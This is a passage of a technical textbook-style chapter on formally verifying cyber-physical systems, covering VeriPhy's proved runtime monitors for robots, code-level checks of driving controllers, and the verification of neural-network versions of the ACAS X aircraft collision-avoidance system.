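The models so far describe the world in cells, battery levels or waypoints. Whether a car can stop in time depends on its speed and distance, which change continuously while the software makes separate decisions several times a second. A hybrid system models both, using discrete steps for the decisions and differential equations for the motion between them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a pipeline that starts with a safety proof about such a model and ends with machine code running on a robot.

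### A logic for programs that contain physics

The proof uses differential dynamic logic. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains how it describes a machine as a hybrid program, a program that may contain differential equations. For a car that approaches an obstacle at distance *d* with speed *v*, one round of the program could be

$$\textit{car} \equiv \big((?\,d \geq S;\ a := A) \cup (a := -B)\big);\ t := 0;\ \{d' = -v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \geq 0 \land t \leq T\}$$

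The symbol ∪ marks a free choice. The controller may brake at rate *B*, or accelerate at rate *A* if the test *d* ≥ *S* succeeds. The car then moves according to the equations in braces for any duration up to the cycle time *T*, but only while its speed is not negative. A star after a program means any number of repetitions, so the formula $[\textit{car}^*]\, d \geq 0$ means "after any number of rounds, whatever the choices, the car has not passed the obstacle". Angle brackets instead of square ones mean "after at least one possible run".

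The safe distance *S* follows from school physics. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 5 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*²/2*B*, here 10 metres. If the car accelerates for one more cycle, it first covers 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s, and then needs another 10.4 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if it has about 11.4 metres free. In general,

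$$S = vT + \frac{A T^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}$$

This calculation covers one cycle. A proof for all time needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true in every round and implies safety. The requirement *d* ≥ 0 is too weak to serve as one, because a car that is one metre from the obstacle at 10 m/s satisfies it and then crashes. The statement that works is that the car can still stop:

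$$v \geq 0 \ \land\ v^2 \leq 2Bd$$

The quantity 2*Bd* − *v*², here called the reserve, stays constant while the car brakes, because its rate of change is −2*Bv* + 2*vB* = 0. While the car accelerates, the reserve shrinks at the rate 2(*A* + *B*)*v*, losing 14.14 over the cycle in the example. With 11.414 metres free, the reserve starts at 14.14 and ends at exactly zero. The invariant still holds, but the car must brake in the next cycle.

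The corridor robot had an invariant of the same kind, *b* ≥ *c* − 1, which an algorithm found by going through 28 states. The car has infinitely many states, so a person often has to supply the invariant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then breaks the claim into smaller ones until only formulas about real numbers remain. A core of under 2,000 lines checks the logical steps, while Mathematica or Z3, both much larger programs, handles the arithmetic. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves a similar driving controller safe this way. The controller tests whether the car has the distance it needs to stay safe for a full cycle, and the invariant requires the same distance with the cycle length set to zero.

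The argument extends to two moving cars in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023). The invariant is that if the front car braked as hard as it could and the rear car braked gently, the rear car would still stop behind the front car. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adds an unknown force that works against the brakes. Its controller keeps an upper bound on the force and lowers that bound when it gets a tighter one.

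An error in the model can also let a faulty controller be proved safe. In this logic, a failed test discards the run, and a formula with square brackets applies only to the remaining runs. Suppose a model repositions the obstacle before every cycle, but only to places where the car could still stop. A faulty controller can then drive the car right up to the obstacle, because the model has to move the obstacle away before the next cycle. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes such errors, which resemble the way some GR(1) controllers win by breaking an assumption. In the corrected model, the controller must also check that its action leaves the assumption satisfiable in the next cycle.

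### Turning the proof into two monitors

The proof covers only the model. As Platzer remarks, proving a model of a bouncing ball does not make a car safer. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, therefore uses the proved model to derive conditions that a program can check while the machine runs.

VeriPhy's main example is a robot simpler than the car. It can set its speed instantly to anything up to a maximum *V*, and it decides at least once every ε seconds. If *d* ≥ ε*V*, it may choose any speed, and otherwise it must stop. To build the controller monitor, ModelPlex asks whether some run of the model's controller could lead from the old values to the new ones, and simplifies the question to arithmetic. With a plus sign for new values, and leaving out the sign conditions on ε and *V*, the result is

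$$\big((d \geq \varepsilon V \land 0 \leq v^+ \leq V) \lor v^+ = 0\big) \land t^+ = 0 \land d^+ = d$$

At a top speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of up to 0.22 seconds, the robot may keep driving only if it has at least 5.5 cm of free space.

The second monitor checks the physics. The model predicts a new distance of exactly *d* − *vt*⁺, which no real sensor would reproduce. The safety proof needs only a weaker fact, that the remaining distance covers the rest of the cycle:

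$$0 \leq t^+ \leq \varepsilon \ \land\ d^+ \geq v(\varepsilon - t^+)$$

This lets the monitor tolerate larger deviations from the model when the robot has more room. If the robot drives at top speed from 75 centimetres, the model predicts 70 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, but the monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 centimetres. From 5.5 centimetres, the model predicts exactly 0.5, so the monitor rejects any reading below the prediction. Platzer's model of a bouncing ball, by contrast, assumes that the ball loses no energy, so any real ball violates its monitors.

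VeriPhy then wraps the robot's ordinary, unverified controller in a program called a sandbox, which repeats five steps:

1. It asks the unverified controller for a decision.
2. If the decision fails the controller monitor, it substitutes the fallback, which stops the robot.
3. It sends the decision to the motors.
4. It reads the sensors.
5. It checks the readings against the physics monitor.

The fallback always passes the controller monitor because the model allows the robot to stop at any time. In effect, the sandbox is a post-posed shield with an added physics check. A KeYmaera X proof shows that every round in which the physics monitor passes preserves the invariant.

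### Crossing the three gaps

Bohrer and colleagues identify three gaps between a proved model and a running program. Each gap needed its own proof, and no single prover suited all three. KeYmaera X handles only hybrid systems. HOL4, a general-purpose prover, had no theory of hybrid systems but could be used to reason about compiled code. Isabelle/HOL, also general-purpose, connected the two.

| Gap | What the team proved | Prover | What remains trusted |
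|---|---|---|---|
| Real physics and its model | If the readings pass the physics monitor, the sandboxed robot stays safe | KeYmaera X, with a second check based on Isabelle/HOL | the arithmetic solvers, the sensors |
| Real numbers and machine numbers | A condition that holds in machine arithmetic also holds for the real numbers | Isabelle/HOL | the hand translation of definitions into HOL4 |
| A permissive model and concrete code | The machine code's control loop follows the sandbox until someone stops it or the physics monitor fails | HOL4, with the CakeML compiler | the sensor and motor functions, memory isolation |

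To address the second gap, the program stores each quantity as an interval between two 32-bit integers. Additions round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the interval always contains the true value. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown. For example, if the interval for the distance ran from 5.4 to 5.6 centimetres, the result of checking whether the robot had 5.5 centimetres free would be unknown. The program treats "unknown" as a failed check and stops the robot. Measuring time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second gives distances in micrometres, so the robot's longest distance of 75 centimetres fits into 20 bits.

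The third gap exists because the model leaves open choices that a program must make. The model permits any speed up to *V*, but the code must send one number to the motors. VeriPhy generates a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler is proved correct down to machine code for ARM and x64 processors. The compiler therefore doesn't have to be trusted without proof, as it did in the Copilot work, where the proof stopped at C.

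The CakeML program interacts with its environment through six functions, including ones that read the sensors, drive the motors and call the unverified controller. A HOL4 specification of about 150 lines defines what each function must do, but the user supplies the functions, and no proof covers them. The user must also ensure that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory.

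Using several provers adds trusted code, so VeriPhy exports each KeYmaera X proof to a separate checker, which has been proved in Isabelle/HOL to accept only true formulas. The sandbox proofs run to about 200,000 steps. The compiled checker took 6.5 seconds on the robot example, while Isabelle/HOL itself would have needed days. An error in KeYmaera X's core would now let a false proof through only if it coincided with an error in Isabelle/HOL. However, the checker assumes that the arithmetic solvers' answers are right, so one wrong answer could undermine the whole chain.

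### The final theorem

The theorem about the machine code distinguishes three ways in which the program can end, apart from running out of memory. It may find that the initial conditions do not hold and do nothing, it may run until someone stops it, or it may find that the physics monitor has failed. The final guarantee concerns the second case:

$$\nu \models \psi$$

Here ψ is the safety condition, *d* ≥ 0 for the robot, and ν is the real state that corresponds to the program's last values. The guarantee requires a proved model, sensor and motor functions that meet their specification, a correct CakeML compiler and enough memory. Since a stop request may come after any cycle, the result holds for every cycle. But sensor readings have replaced the differential equation in the sandbox, so the theorem covers only the moments of measurement. Safety between measurements still depends on the robot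 moving as the model describes.

If the physics monitor fails, the program immediately leaves the control loop and reports a violation. The user's code may then try to recover, for example by stopping the robot, but the proof no longer covers what happens. An obstacle that rushes at the robot may hit it even after the robot has stopped. Bohrer and colleagues write that a best-effort stop kept the robot safe in simulation, but the caption of their simulation plot describes the runs with violated physics as collisions caused by the environment.

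### The robot's test drives

The team tested the code on a GoPiGo3, a small robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. Its laser sensor detects about 94 percent of obstacles and measures distance to within three centimetres. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the sensor's driver software. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s.

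One unverified controller behaved correctly, and the other suddenly switched to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over from the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away from it. The robot also stopped when an obstacle moved towards it, and followed one that moved away. Bohrer and colleagues plot individual runs and do not report how often the fallback acted, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would interrupt a normal drive.

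The proof assumes exact sensor readings and instant stopping. The real robot needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from top speed, so the team built this distance into the sensor reading and left a margin of about three centimetres for sensor and motor errors. The margin is sensible, but the proofs don't cover it. In simulation, the physics monitor accepted small disturbances and raised an alarm for large ones. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses part of the problem by deriving monitors that provably allow for uncertain sensors and imprecise motors.

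### Following waypoints at higher speed

A robot that never moves satisfies the 2018 theorem. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used VeriPhy for a car that accelerates, steers along arcs and has to reach its destination. They proved that whenever the car is within distance ε of its waypoint, it obeys the speed limits there. Avoiding collisions then depends on the planner choosing safe waypoints.

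A second theorem, on progress, shows that as long as the car is moving and has not passed the waypoint, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes it there at a permitted speed. As in supervisory control, this guarantees only that the goal remains reachable.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X and the progress proof 589. The finished proofs run in 23 and 73 seconds. The braking rate, cycle time and tolerance appear in them as symbols, so a team with a similar vehicle can substitute its own values without redoing the proofs.

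The team tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model's. A "bang-bang" controller steered either hard left or hard right, and three PD controllers steered in proportion to the error. Amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The table shows how often the physics monitor failed with a tolerance of one metre.

| Course | Bang-bang | Slowest PD | Fastest PD | Human |
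|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 36.8% | 8.2% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 4.0% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 48% |

The controller monitor failed far less often, in 0.1 to 4.7 percent of cases. Bohrer and colleagues observed no safety violations and conclude that the guarantees apply most of the time. That is true of the PD controllers on the two slower courses. On the fast course, at an average of 29.5 m/s, the physics monitor failed two times out of three, so the proof usually did not apply and does not account for the car's safety there.

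VeriPhy also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules rather than acting as an opponent. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced Kaisar, a proof language for hybrid games, in which an adversary makes some of the choices, and used it to re-prove the straight-line and two-dimensional driving examples.

### Code that follows the model closely

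VeriPhy preserves safety but leaves all other behaviour to the unverified controller. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes (Full Version)*, aim to generate code that behaves like the whole model. Their modelling language, Hybrid CSP, describes processes that run in parallel, follow differential equations and exchange messages. The generated C program replaces each differential equation with a step-by-step numerical approximation.

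Wang and colleagues prove approximate bisimulation, because the approximation differs slightly from the true solution and exact bisimulation is therefore impossible. Matching steps may differ in time and in value, each by up to a fixed tolerance. If the model keeps a robot ten centimetres from a wall and the tolerance is one centimetre, the program keeps it at least nine centimetres away. The proof would not guarantee safety for a model that only just avoids the wall, so the theorem requires the model to be robust against small deviations. For a given step size, the error bound can grow exponentially with the duration of a motion.

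This route preserves more of the model's behaviour than VeriPhy does, but the proof stops at C, so the compiler must still be trusted. VeriPhy's physics monitor may detect that a real robot's brakes have weakened, which a numerical approximation of the physics cannot do.

*Mars 2.0*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, embeds this code generator in a longer pipeline. It begins with diagrams in Simulink/Stateflow and AADL, which engineers already use to draw control systems and computer hardware. This is more practical for industry than starting with a hand-written hybrid program. A translator with a correctness proof turns the diagrams into Hybrid CSP, and users verify the result in Isabelle/HOL or with a more automatic prover. The last stage generates C or SystemC, a language for modelling hardware and software together. Zhan and colleagues object that the route from KeYmaera X to code considers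 only the discrete part of the model. That is a fair description of what the code computes, but VeriPhy does use the continuous part to derive its physics monitor.

### Starting from existing driving code

Car makers usually have controller code before they have a formal model. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, which checks such code directly. The paper applies it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and to lane keeping.

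A contract separates cruise control from lane keeping. Cruise control must keep the speed at or below $\sqrt{g\mu/\kappa}$, for friction μ and curvature κ, so that the tyres hold the road. At μ = 0.8, a bend with a radius of 50 metres allows about 71 km/h. Lane keeping assumes that the speed is within fixed limits.

For each task, an algorithm computes a safe set *S*, which contains the states from which some controller could keep the car safe for ever. A bounded model checker, a tool that explores a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, then examines the C++ function *control* for every state *x* in the set and every permitted disturbance *w*, such as braking by the car in front:

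$$x \in S \ \rightarrow\ \textit{next}(x, \textit{control}(x), w) \in S$$

This is the same inductive step as in the braking proof, and checking it takes only one control cycle. The set serves as the invariant, and an algorithm finds it instead of a person. The drawback is a simpler model of the car, with linear equations and 0.2-second time steps.

Two of the seven controllers passed and five failed. The two that passed were model-predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead using the same equations as the check, and they took 6.1 and 7.8 minutes to verify. Four of the failures took between 2.5 and 5.1 minutes to find. The fifth failing controller was a neural network with 30 hidden neurons, and the model checker timed out on it after an hour. Nenchev and colleagues then substituted a smaller network to check the surrounding code, and used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to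 check the original network. These checks and two spot checks of the original code took 21.4 minutes in total and produced a counterexample.

A failure here does not prove that a car would crash in normal driving. The safe set includes states from which only near-perfect action can keep the car safe, and a cautious controller might never enter them. A lane-keeping controller failed at first but passed after Nenchev and colleagues doubled one of its tuning parameters. The printed formula for one cruise controller makes the car speed up when it is already going too fast. This looks like a misprint, because that controller brakes slightly in the reported counterexample.

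CoCoSaFe finds errors before anyone drives the car, without an onboard monitor. It assumes perfect perception and a correct model throughout the drive. Nenchev and colleagues suggest also using the computed safe sets as runtime monitors, which would make their method more like VeriPhy's.

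## Aircraft collision avoidance: from optimised table to neural network

Nenchev and colleagues' model checker timed out on a neural network with 30 hidden neurons. Researchers who build verifiers for neural networks often test them on a set of 45 larger networks, each with 300 neurons. These networks produce turn advice for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. They are research prototypes trained on an early version of ACAS Xu, a member of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems.

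A collision avoidance system is the last safeguard when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how ACAS X differs from its predecessor TCAS, which large airliners must carry. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It projects both flight paths forward and picks the mildest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. As traffic grew, TCAS issued more needless alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing a rule would affect safety. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a program computes in advance.

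ACAS X is now an international standard. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft with pilots, gives vertical advisories such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xu can also advise turns.

### Computing the table

The table comes from a Markov decision process with two aircraft, the system's own and an intruder. For vertical advisories, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft are horizontally close. Reducing the horizontal geometry to τ keeps the table manageable. The actions are the advisories, and the transition probabilities reflect the intruder's unpredictable movements and the pilot's delay in responding. The model assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

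Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards from τ = 0. The expected cost of advisory *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *C* is the immediate cost and *T* the probability of each next state. The minimum assumes that the system will choose the best advisory from then on, and the algorithm has already computed those later costs.

A small example uses ten-second steps and altitude differences in multiples of 200 feet. The penalty is 1,000 for being level with the intruder at τ = 0 and 10 for each alert. Without an alert, the altitude difference stays the same with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down by 200 feet with probability 0.25 each. A "climb" alert adds 200 feet to each outcome, and a "descend" alert subtracts 200.

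Suppose the aircraft is 200 feet above the intruder with ten seconds left. Without an alert, it drifts down to the intruder's level with probability 0.25, so the expected cost is 250. The expected cost of "Descend" is 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 510. The expected cost of "Climb" is only 10, because none of its outcomes puts the aircraft level with the intruder. The second row of the table shows these costs.

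| Height above intruder | Time left | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 10 s | 500 | 260 | 260 |
| 200 ft | 10 s | 250 | 10 | 510 |
| 400 ft | 10 s | 0 | 10 | 260 |
| 400 ft | 20 s | 2.5 | 10 | 80 |

The last row is calculated from the lowest costs in the rows above it. At 400 feet with 20 seconds left, the aircraft has a 0.25 probability of drifting down to 200 feet, where the best advisory has a cost of 10. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 2.5, which is lower than the cost of an immediate alert, so the system issues no alert.

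The resulting policy is optimal for the model, but some risk remains. An aircraft at the same altitude as the intruder ten seconds before they meet still has a one in four chance of a near-collision with the best advisory.

During flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries and, if the sensors leave the state uncertain, averages the costs over the possible states. If, with ten seconds left, the aircraft in the example is equally likely to be level with the intruder or 200 feet above it, the average cost is 135 for "climb", 375 for no alert and 385 for "descend". ACAS X deals with uncertainty about the current state only at this lookup, whereas DeepDECS includes perception errors when it designs the controller.

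### Replacing the table with networks

The full table is too large for many aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw result of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The ACAS Xu table still exceeds two gigabytes after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

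Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced storage about a thousandfold. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, *x*), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

The ACAS Xu prototype has five advisories: weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). Its state has seven variables. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. Five previous advisories and nine time values give 45 networks. Each network receives the other five variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Using several small networks is faster than using one large one because only one small network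 has to run at a time.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, because some ACAS X systems were not publicly available. The VerticalCAS networks reduced a table of 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 97.9 percent for HorizontalCAS. These percentages do not show whether the differing advisories are harmless. The verification results for these networks and for the ACAS Xu prototype do not apply to the standardised ACAS X, which uses a table.

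### Proofs about a single output

The first proofs about the prototype each covered one run of one network. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Infinitely many inputs fit this condition, so testing cannot cover them all. Guy Katz and colleagues published the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and used it to check the networks against ten such properties. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds.

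A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 4, and its output is

$$y = \max(0,\,x-1) + \max(0,\,3-x)$$

Let *y* be the cost of flying straight on minus the cost of turning. The network then always advises a turn if *y* is always positive. Each neuron is either active or outputs zero, which gives four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output |
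|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| active | zero | 3 to 4 | *x* − 1, at least 2 |
| zero | active | 0 to 1 | 3 − *x*, at least 2 |
| zero | zero | none | none |

Within each case the network is a linear function, so standard methods for linear problems can determine whether *y* can be zero or negative. No case allows this, which proves the property.

A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary.

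Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, making 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them as a benchmark. The original verification took seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates bounds on the probability that a random input violates a property. For one of the ten properties, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of the earlier tool ProbStar and took a similar time to compute.

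Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move from one advisory to the next.

### A collision that the system causes

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole closed loop. They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near-collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation. The prototype should prevent this in every encounter that begins outside its range of 60,760 feet.

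Bak and Tran first simplified the problem by rounding the state before it reaches the network, which is called state quantisation. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in the same box then receive the same advisory, and running the network once is enough to find that advisory. The number of neurons affects only how long each run takes.

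They then searched backwards from the near-collisions:

1. Take a box of near-collision states and the advisory that the aircraft has just followed.
2. Calculate exactly where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that region, and keep only those in which a network would have given this advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states.

If no states remain, no encounter can lead to that box. If the search reaches a distance beyond 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that ends in a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replay this encounter without rounding to check that the original networks fail too.

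The near-collisions filled 1,267,200 boxes. The search usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute. In one encounter at equal altitude, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder starts 61,462 feet away and approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If the aircraft flew straight, the intruder would miss it by more than 4,000 feet. But after seven seconds the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps the aircraft turning right until the end. After 61 seconds, the two are 254 feet apart.

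The property about an intruder straight ahead does not cover this encounter, since the intruder comes from behind. A property for intruders behind the aircraft would be hard to write because the danger builds up gradually. A weak turn changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees per second, but 54 seconds of turning add up to almost 90 degrees. An engineer would have to work out where each turn leads before specifying which turns to forbid.

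In another encounter, which lasts more than two and a half minutes, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the angle the likely cause of the changed advisory. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump makes the HorizontalCAS table hard to learn, and propose giving networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

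Random simulation would have found only some of these failures. For aircraft at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions in every 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft differed in vertical speed, the average was 0.07. Even over 150 million encounters of each kind, all the failures involved a slow aircraft, flying at no more than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

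With the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method took about 32 minutes to prove that the system with rounding was safe. The proof does not cover the original networks, but engineers could add the rounding to the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table itself, so the failures may come from the table as well as from its compression.

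### Turning a hybrid proof into a condition on the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive the property of a single output from a proof about the physics. They start with a model in differential dynamic logic that permits many possible decisions and is already proved safe. From this proof they take the invariant and a controller monitor. VeriPhy evaluates such a monitor in every control cycle. Teuber and colleagues instead prove in advance that the network will always satisfy it:

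$$\textit{invariant}(x) \rightarrow \textit{monitor}(x, \textit{network}(x))$$

If this holds for every state *x*, the model permits every decision the network makes, so the safety proof applies to the network for an unlimited time. The verifier only has to examine one decision at a time, because the existing proof covers what follows from it.

The braking car from the VeriPhy section illustrates the condition. At 10 m/s with 11 metres free, the car satisfies the invariant because it can still stop, but the monitor rejects acceleration because the safe distance *S* is about 11.4 metres. A network that accelerates the car in this state violates the condition, even if the car has never crashed in a test.

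Such conditions contain squares and products, such as the squared speed in a braking distance, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some counterexamples may be false because they lie in the gap between a curve and its bounds, so Mosaic checks each one again with the exact formula. Around a counterexample, every ReLU stays either active or inactive, which makes the network a single linear function, so this second check involves only the network's few inputs. For the aircraft networks, a simpler method could have produced up to 39 trillion linear problems, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

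Teuber and colleagues applied the method to vertical collision avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each. They considered intruders in level flight and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". Each row of the table stands for the network that runs after the given advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
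| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

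The times for the unsafe networks include finding every region with counterexamples. The first counterexample took between 2.4 and 83 minutes to find. In one case, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network reverses the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. An avoidable near-collision follows six seconds later.

Two of the eight networks passed, but the system switches networks whenever the advisory changes, so it is proved safe only if all eight pass. The two "safe" verdicts also hold only if the intruder flies level. When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

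### Following encounters forwards

Most other closed-loop tools start from a set of initial states and calculate where the system could be after each time step. Teuber and colleagues object that these tools usually stop after a fixed number of seconds, whereas a cruise control system must be safe on a trip of any length. Each step also adds some approximation error. According to Bak and Tran, earlier analyses of this kind of the ACAS Xu prototype covered only small sets of initial states.

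A forward analysis can give a guarantee without a time limit if the set of reachable states stops changing. Julian and Kochenderfer achieved this for VerticalCAS with a level intruder. They divided the state space into 653,600 cells and used the verifier Reluval to find which advisories the networks could give in each cell, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. They then moved the cells forward second by second. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft became horizontally close, and it contained no near-collisions.

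This proof is consistent with the failures that Teuber and colleagues found, because the two teams examined networks of different sizes and made different assumptions about the pilot. Julian and Kochenderfer also covered only states that can arise when the networks control the encounter from its beginning. Teuber and colleagues checked every state that satisfies the invariant, including some that the networks' earlier advisories might never produce.

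The forward proof holds if the aircraft's acceleration stays within 5 ft/s² of the expected value. It failed when Julian and Kochenderfer assumed a three-second pilot delay, because the networks kept reversing an advisory that the pilot had not yet followed. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored safety.

For HorizontalCAS, the forward analysis took 227 hours of processor time and covered only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Bak and Tran proved their rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu prototype safe at the same speeds in 61 seconds, but that proof did not reveal the failures at other speeds.

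Like the drone's safety game, a forward analysis treats rare and common sequences of pilot errors alike. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate probabilities instead. In their model, a pilot told to climb or descend accelerates in the wrong direction with probability 0.2 each second. If a cell allows several advisories, the calculation uses the most dangerous one, and it assumes the worst next cell for each possible acceleration. The result is therefore an upper bound on the true probability.

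For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft become horizontally close, the probability of a near-collision is below 0.0605 from any starting state. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. The 6 percent figure applies to the worst starting state and includes the approximation error, so it is not an estimate of the risk in a typical encounter. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The method also exposed a programming error in how the team had generated the networks' policy.

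### Intruders that manoeuvre

Both the backward search and the condition on the network assume that the intruder does not manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this assumption by treating the encounter as a hybrid game. The pilot of the system's own aircraft has a winning strategy if some choice of vertical acceleration avoids a near-collision whatever the intruder does.

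ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. In the game, the pilot therefore commits to an acceleration first, and the intruder may then change its own as often as it likes. Let $a_{lo}$ be the acceleration that the advisory requires against an intruder in steady flight, and let *c* be the intruder's greatest vertical acceleration. The pilot accelerates at $a_{lo} + c$ until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed relative to the intruder. From then on, an acceleration of *c* is enough to keep the intruder from catching up. The strategy requires

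$$a_{max} \geq a_{lo} + c$$

where $a_{max}$ is the greatest vertical acceleration of the system's own aircraft. For most advisories, $a_{lo}$ is a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, *g*. If the intruder can reach *g*/8, the aircraft must be capable of 3*g*/8. No strategy can guarantee safety against an intruder that is more manoeuvrable in every respect.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved the strategies in KeYmaera X, establishing which advisories are safe in which states. A safe advisory leaves the pilot a way to avoid the intruder, but the pilot still has to take it. They used symbols for quantities such as $a_{lo}$, so the result can also apply to later versions of the ACAS X table. They did not verify the table itself, which has about 29 million interpolation regions and would require at least half a trillion cases.

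Requiring every advisory to be safe forever would lead to strong alerts too early in an encounter. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore also consider advisories that are safe for a limited time, provided a later advisory can keep the aircraft safe.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues avoid the difficulty of verifying a network by storing corrections to its errors. Their Safety Net runs the trained network on every entry in the original table and records the correct advisory wherever the network's answer is wrong. In flight, the software uses the stored advisory if there is one and the network's answer otherwise, so a poor network only makes the list of corrections longer.

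The check covers about 36 million entries for VerticalCAS and about 2 million for HorizontalCAS. In the best designs, the networks were right for at least 97 percent of the entries. These networks and their corrections took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times less for VerticalCAS.

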